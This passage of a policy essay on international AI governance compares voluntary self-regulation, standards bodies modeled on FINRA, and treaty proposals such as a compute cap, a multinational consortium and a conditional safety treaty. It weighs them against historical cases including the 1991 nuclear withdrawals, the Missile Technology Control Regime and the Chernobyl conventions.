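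### Self-regulation under the threat of law

Companies may also behave better to prevent a law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett tested this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), using American data on toxic releases from 1988 to 1992. They used conservation group membership to measure how likely a state was to regulate. Factories in states with more members reduced their toxic emissions more. Environmentally minded neighbours might have put pressure on factories in other ways, so the threat of law may not explain the whole difference.

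In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied whether American factories subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves. Factories were more likely to do so when regulators often inspected them and their competitors, and less likely when they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment. Factories with poor records tended not to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

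The two studies are more compatible than they may seem. The prospect of a law can persuade companies to act, but a company that fears the law may promise whatever will avert it. Regular inspection then matters more than the original threat. This is consistent with the experience of Responsible Care, which began without inspections and had a poor record on pollution.

By this standard, the promises AI companies have made in the United States have weak support. The administration behind the White House accord had rejected mandatory licensing and preferred self-policing, so the companies had little reason to fear that breaking the accord would lead to a strict federal law. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could have stronger support because, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), it is modeled on the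 Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

FINRA, a private organisation, regularly fines brokers and bars them from the industry. It can do so because federal law requires nearly all firms that deal in securities with the public to join, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. A broker that resigned in protest would lose its business. Without a similar law, an AI developer that disliked a ruling could leave the organisation that issued it.

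Bayer hopes her organisation can do without state coercion, but the financial precedents give that hope little support. Supervisors enforce the Basel rules, regulators back the banks that shun listed countries, and federal law backs FINRA. The main exception is browser makers, who ruined certificate authorities without government help. The financial bodies did avoid having an international organisation give orders to states. National officials enforced the common rules under laws their own legislatures had passed.

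That could be enough for a company like Halvik, but Torland's government would be responsible for enforcing the rules against itself. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-treaty arrangement through which states coordinate controls on exports of arms and of technology with military uses, has already run into trouble with a powerful member. Each state enforces the agreed list through its own licences, and changes to the list require consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports accusations that Russia has undermined the arrangement by blocking updates. In 2024 the United States and several allies introduced matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement. They could protect their own technology this way, but they could not make Russia adopt the same controls.

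## What a binding treaty could add

Supporters of an AI treaty think that only binding law can hold rivals to mutual limits, let inspectors enter sites in other countries, and outlast the governments that signed it.

### Mutual limits

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. This could be true if, for example, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They would then not be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by racing whatever the other does. The payoffs below are invented, with the American gain first.

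| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the American government thinks there is a probability *p* that China will hold back. It expects 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60% will race, although it would prefer that both hold back.

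A treaty could help here without punishing anyone, if ratification and inspections raised each side's confidence in the other from 60% to 70%. A political commitment with the same inspections might do nearly as well. But if a government thinks winning the race is worth 10 rather than 3, it will race however much it trusts the other side. The disagreement about whether restraint is rational is largely about how much winning is worth.

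### Inspections and changes of government

The legal case for a treaty is stronger for inspections, because private companies own most of the sites. An American president who promised to let Chinese inspectors into a Google data centre would need legal power to make Google admit them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an example of how a treaty can provide that power. The United States ratified the convention in 1997, and a year later Congress passed a law that lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, with a warrant if the owner refuses.

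The same law lets the president refuse a "challenge" inspection if it might threaten national security. Members can request these inspections when they suspect another member of cheating, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. A right to inspect is therefore less useful than it looks if using it means accusing a great power.

States have also accepted inspections without a treaty. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly all the other European states made a political commitment to let one another inspect large military exercises, without a right to refuse. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the next year. But the Soviet army controlled the land, so there was no private owner to object, and inspecting a frontier AI developer would reveal more secrets than observing a military exercise.

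Treaties are less durable than their supporters hope. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Donald Trump withdrew it from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, each after six months' notice and without a Senate vote. In January 2026 Trump ordered the country out of the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Chatham House cites such exits as one reason international institutions are now too weak to govern AI. A notice period does give the other side time to react. The laws that carry out a treaty may also outlast it, since a president can't normally repeal them alone.

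### Proposals to stop development

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents a draft treaty that would prohibit any civilian or military AI system trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Systems above 10²¹ operations would need safeguards such as outside audits. At the rate used earlier for Nvidia's H100, about 300 chips would reach the higher threshold in 100 days, and a single chip would reach the lower one in a month.

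Developers passed the higher limit years ago. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated twenty times as much computing. The draft bans possession and use as well as development, so it would now outlaw the models that more than a billion people use. It also counts only 32-bit operations, a relatively precise kind of arithmetic, while developers do most of their training with shorter numbers. A literal reading would let them exceed the limit many times over. Yearly conferences could correct such mistakes, but a state that benefited from a mistake would have little reason to agree to the correction.

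Even this strict treaty postpones inspections. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate in good faith a protocol on outside evaluators. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would work in one of the most secure facilities on Earth, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Members would make cloud companies block large training runs everywhere else. Countries that stayed out or broke the rules would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them, while members would share the benefits of the consortium's work.

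A single developer would end the race among companies, but nobody outside the consortium could check its work by repeating it. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralisation could slow safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They also see a conflict between admitting every country and keeping secrets. They do not discuss whether governments would agree.

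*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. Keeping them available removes the most obvious objection to a cap set below the level of existing models.

### The conditional treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the compute cap, the consortium and other proposals, and then offered their own. Under their conditional AI safety treaty, a developer could keep training larger models unless a test gave a reason to stop:

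1. Government AI safety institutes set a threshold of computing power and revise it as methods improve.
2. A developer above the threshold submits its model to the institutes at intervals during training, with access to the model's inner workings. Accredited private firms audit the developer's security and management.
3. If the institutes are not convinced that the risk is acceptable, the developer's government must make sure that it pauses.

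The treaty would need both the United States and China to join, and would cover military models. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used, and inspectors could make routine or challenge visits.

Nobody yet knows how to do the second step well. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that tests can't certify a system as safe. An honest institute might therefore never be convinced, which would turn the conditional treaty into a ban, or it might approve any model that passed the available tests.

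Trust is a further problem because, for security reasons, an institute may be able to examine closely only the models developed in its own country. A Chinese institute would then decide whether a Chinese model was safe, and the US government would have to trust its judgment. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that inspections by an international body could reduce this suspicion. That body could count chips fairly easily, but it would struggle to check an institute's verdict on a secret military model.

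### A small binding core

Stauffacher wants a much smaller treaty, with most cooperation left outside it. His plan for ICT4Peace, published in July 2026, has three layers. A binding core would cover loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. Outside the treaty, states and developers would voluntarily share test methods, formats for incident reports and ways of documenting models. Each country would decide everything else for itself, including its rules on content and data and its industrial policy.

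The UN's scientific panel on AI would review the threshold for the core at fixed intervals. The obligations would depend on what a system can do, not who built it, and Stauffacher thinks rivals could therefore negotiate them. He is probably right that this is fairer than export controls aimed at one country. But "military harm" is an awkward phrase for a treaty that armies would have to accept, and his plan leaves out who would inspect a site and what would happen to a violator.

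| Proposal | What states would give up | Who would check | What would follow a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | All systems above 10²⁴ operations | States report their own chips; inspections come later | A report to the Security Council |
| Consortium | All advanced development outside it | Cloud companies, and members checking one another | Loss of access to chips |
| Conditional treaty | Training that the institutes judge too risky | Safety institutes, auditors and inspectors | The home government must impose a pause |
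| Binding core | Freedom to run extreme risks above 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations | Not specified | Not specified |

Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the specific rules to later protocols. This would let states start before they agree on the details. Scholefield and colleagues report that Villalobos and Maas would list the protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them, so that the convention doesn't remain a statement of good intentions.

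### Duties that states already have

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings about AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Harold Koh was the State Department's chief lawyer under Barack Obama.

Those efforts could build on the general duty states already have to take reasonable care that activities on their territory don't seriously harm other countries. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State. The International Court of Justice applied the same duty to climate change in a 2025 advisory opinion. A government would struggle to argue that an AI disaster was unforeseeable if the heads of AI companies in its country had publicly predicted one.

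The duty, however, is too general to prevent much. Nobody has settled how careful a government must be with a risk that some experts put at 10% and others near zero. The United States stopped accepting the court's general jurisdiction in the 1980s, so another country would usually need American consent to sue it there. A treaty could define reasonable care, for example as a set of tests before release, and name someone to settle disputes.

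### What studies of treaties have found

Whether a treaty would change what states do is a separate question. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) asks whether states should use international law to govern AI at all. The broadest evidence comes from *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. They gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects, in fields from human rights to the environment and security, and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones.

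Most of the treaties studied had not achieved what their drafters intended. The exceptions were treaties on trade and finance, which consistently worked. In other fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve the results.

The finding is a reason not to assume that signing a treaty solves the problem, but it doesn't show that an AI treaty would fail. States choose which treaties to join, so it is hard to know what they would have done otherwise. Arms control is also hard to study statistically. The INF Treaty had only two main parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, which destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991, with inspectors from each side monitoring the other. There are too few similar cases to test the treaty's effect statistically, but few people would call it a failure for that reason.

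The exceptions may be the most useful finding for AI. Scholefield and colleagues connect them with Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, which relies on trade restrictions. The consortium's chip controls would also count as enforcement. Stauffacher's core has no enforcement so far, so it is closer to the kind of treaty that Hoffman and colleagues found ineffective.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

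The best-known case of rivals disarming without a treaty began on 27 September 1991. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range, ground-launched missiles, about 2,000 weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same but didn't wait for an answer. After a failed coup in August, he worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, and the START treaty on long-range weapons had just taken nine years to negotiate.

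Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of the year, but in January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed the promises for Russia and added to them. Russia had brought the tactical weapons back from the other former Soviet republics by May, and the United States finished its withdrawal by July. A treaty signed in the autumn of 1991 would probably still have been waiting for ratification by then.

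Neither side could inspect the other's cuts, and they never agreed to exchange figures. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 weapons to more than 20,000, so nobody could work out how many Russia still had by subtracting the ones it said it had destroyed. In 2004 an American official accused Russia of not fully keeping its promises. Russia replied that it had acted out of goodwill and was under no obligation.

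This case is strong evidence that informal restraint can happen quickly and survive the collapse of one of the states that promised it. It is weaker evidence that states will give up weapons they still want. With the Warsaw Pact gone, American generals had little use for nuclear artillery in Germany, and both governments feared that someone might steal the Soviet weapons. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* suggests that a shared instinct for self-preservation may allow cooperation where formal regulation is hard to achieve. The events of 1991 support that claim for weapons that frighten their owners. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions is similar, since few leaders want to hand over that decision. Holding back a model that might win a war is much harder, and a rival would want to verify it.

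The Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding but has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it in the 1970s, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The contrast with the INF Treaty, which had inspections, suggests that inspections matter more than legal form, although a treaty may be what gets inspectors in.

### Missile exports

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal arrangement that the G7 countries announced in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles. It now has 35 members, which apply common guidelines through their own export laws. Under these guidelines, members should almost always refuse to export a missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres.

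The regime has had some success. Argentina gave up its Condor II missile in the early 1990s, under American pressure and as foreign technology became harder to buy. But North Korea built missiles anyway and sold them to Iran and Pakistan. China, which has never been a member, promised to follow the guidelines in 1992. In return, the United States lifted sanctions on Chinese companies, but it imposed new ones the next year over sales to Pakistan.

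Powerful members can also reinterpret the guidelines. The United States wanted to sell large drones more freely but could not persuade the other members to relax the rules, so in 2020 it announced that it would unilaterally treat slower drones more leniently. A treaty might have made this more embarrassing, but it probably would not have prevented it.

The regime would be a reasonable template for keeping dangerous AI models or chips from countries that don't have them, but a poor one for restraint between the United States and China, because it never limited its members' own missiles.

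### From voluntary rules to binding ones

A voluntary arrangement can provide the text for a later treaty. In 1984 and 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on how countries should warn and help one another after a nuclear accident. Governments showed little interest in making them binding. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and the Soviet Union failed to warn its neighbours. Negotiators turned the guidelines into two conventions, which states adopted five months after the accident.

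Forests, by contrast, still have no global treaty. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, many rich countries wanted a binding convention on forests, but Malaysia, India and others refused. The summit instead adopted a non-legally binding statement of principles, and governments agreed on another non-binding text in 2007. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the world lost about 420 million hectares of forest to deforestation between 1990 and 2020.

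The voluntary texts may not have prevented a forest treaty, since the countries that opposed one in 1992 might have kept opposing it without them. But the texts did give governments an answer when critics asked what they were doing. The White House accord could serve the same purpose for AI, especially since Trump has praised the companies for policing themselves.

The campaign for AI red lines hopes to follow the nuclear path. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* describes a route from agreed limits to a binding treaty. Voluntary work seems most likely to help if it produces something negotiators can reuse, such as a tested definition of a serious incident, rather than a declaration that AI should be safe, which gives them very little to copy.

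### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House thinks that a binding agreement is close to impossible under present conditions, and that only a crisis may change this. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and makes it harder for opponents to block them. But the opportunity is brief, and governments can waste it.

The think tank compared three crises to find out why. After the 2008 financial crash, every major economy was suffering at once, experts understood the cause, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, malicious software that locked users out of their files, infected more than 200,000 computers in about a day. It led Britain to reorganise its cyber defences but changed little internationally, because no international institution had the authority to respond. COVID-19 killed millions of people but led to few lasting international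 arrangements. Governments argued about its origin, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines.

By these standards, many AI crises would resemble COVID-19. If an AI-assisted attack shut down the American power grid, Washington would probably blame a foreign enemy. If a Chinese developer lost control of a model, American companies might present it as proof that only they could be trusted. A failure that froze banks in New York, London and Shanghai on the same day would be a better basis for an agreement. However, the 2008 crash, Chatham House's most successful example, led to the Financial Stability Board and new Basel standards, not a treaty.

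Waiting is also a dangerous strategy for catastrophic risks, because the first real crisis could be the catastrophe. Chatham House doesn't recommend waiting idly. It wants governments to prepare several things now:

- draft agreements in separate parts, so that negotiators can use the ones that fit the crisis
- AI safety institutes with a formal role in emergencies, and the money to perform it
- technical means of shutting down a model or distributing a repair quickly
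- private channels between governments, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow

Its model for the drafts is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States led work on a draft years before enough countries were ready to accept one, so negotiators already had a text when those countries were ready. The Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with strong support from American manufacturers, so a treaty can still pass when industry wants it.

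Many AI treaties have been drafted, including Miotti's and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the If Anyone Builds It website and acknowledges that its writers are not well versed in international law. But frontier AI still lacks the more demanding kind of text Chatham House has in mind, one in which governments have already agreed on the main duties and how to verify compliance.

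The private channels are further along. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Officials who know whom to call could keep their governments from mistaking an accident for an attack. They could also agree in advance on what each country would have to show the other after an accident, which would be much harder to negotiate once one was accusing the other of causing it.
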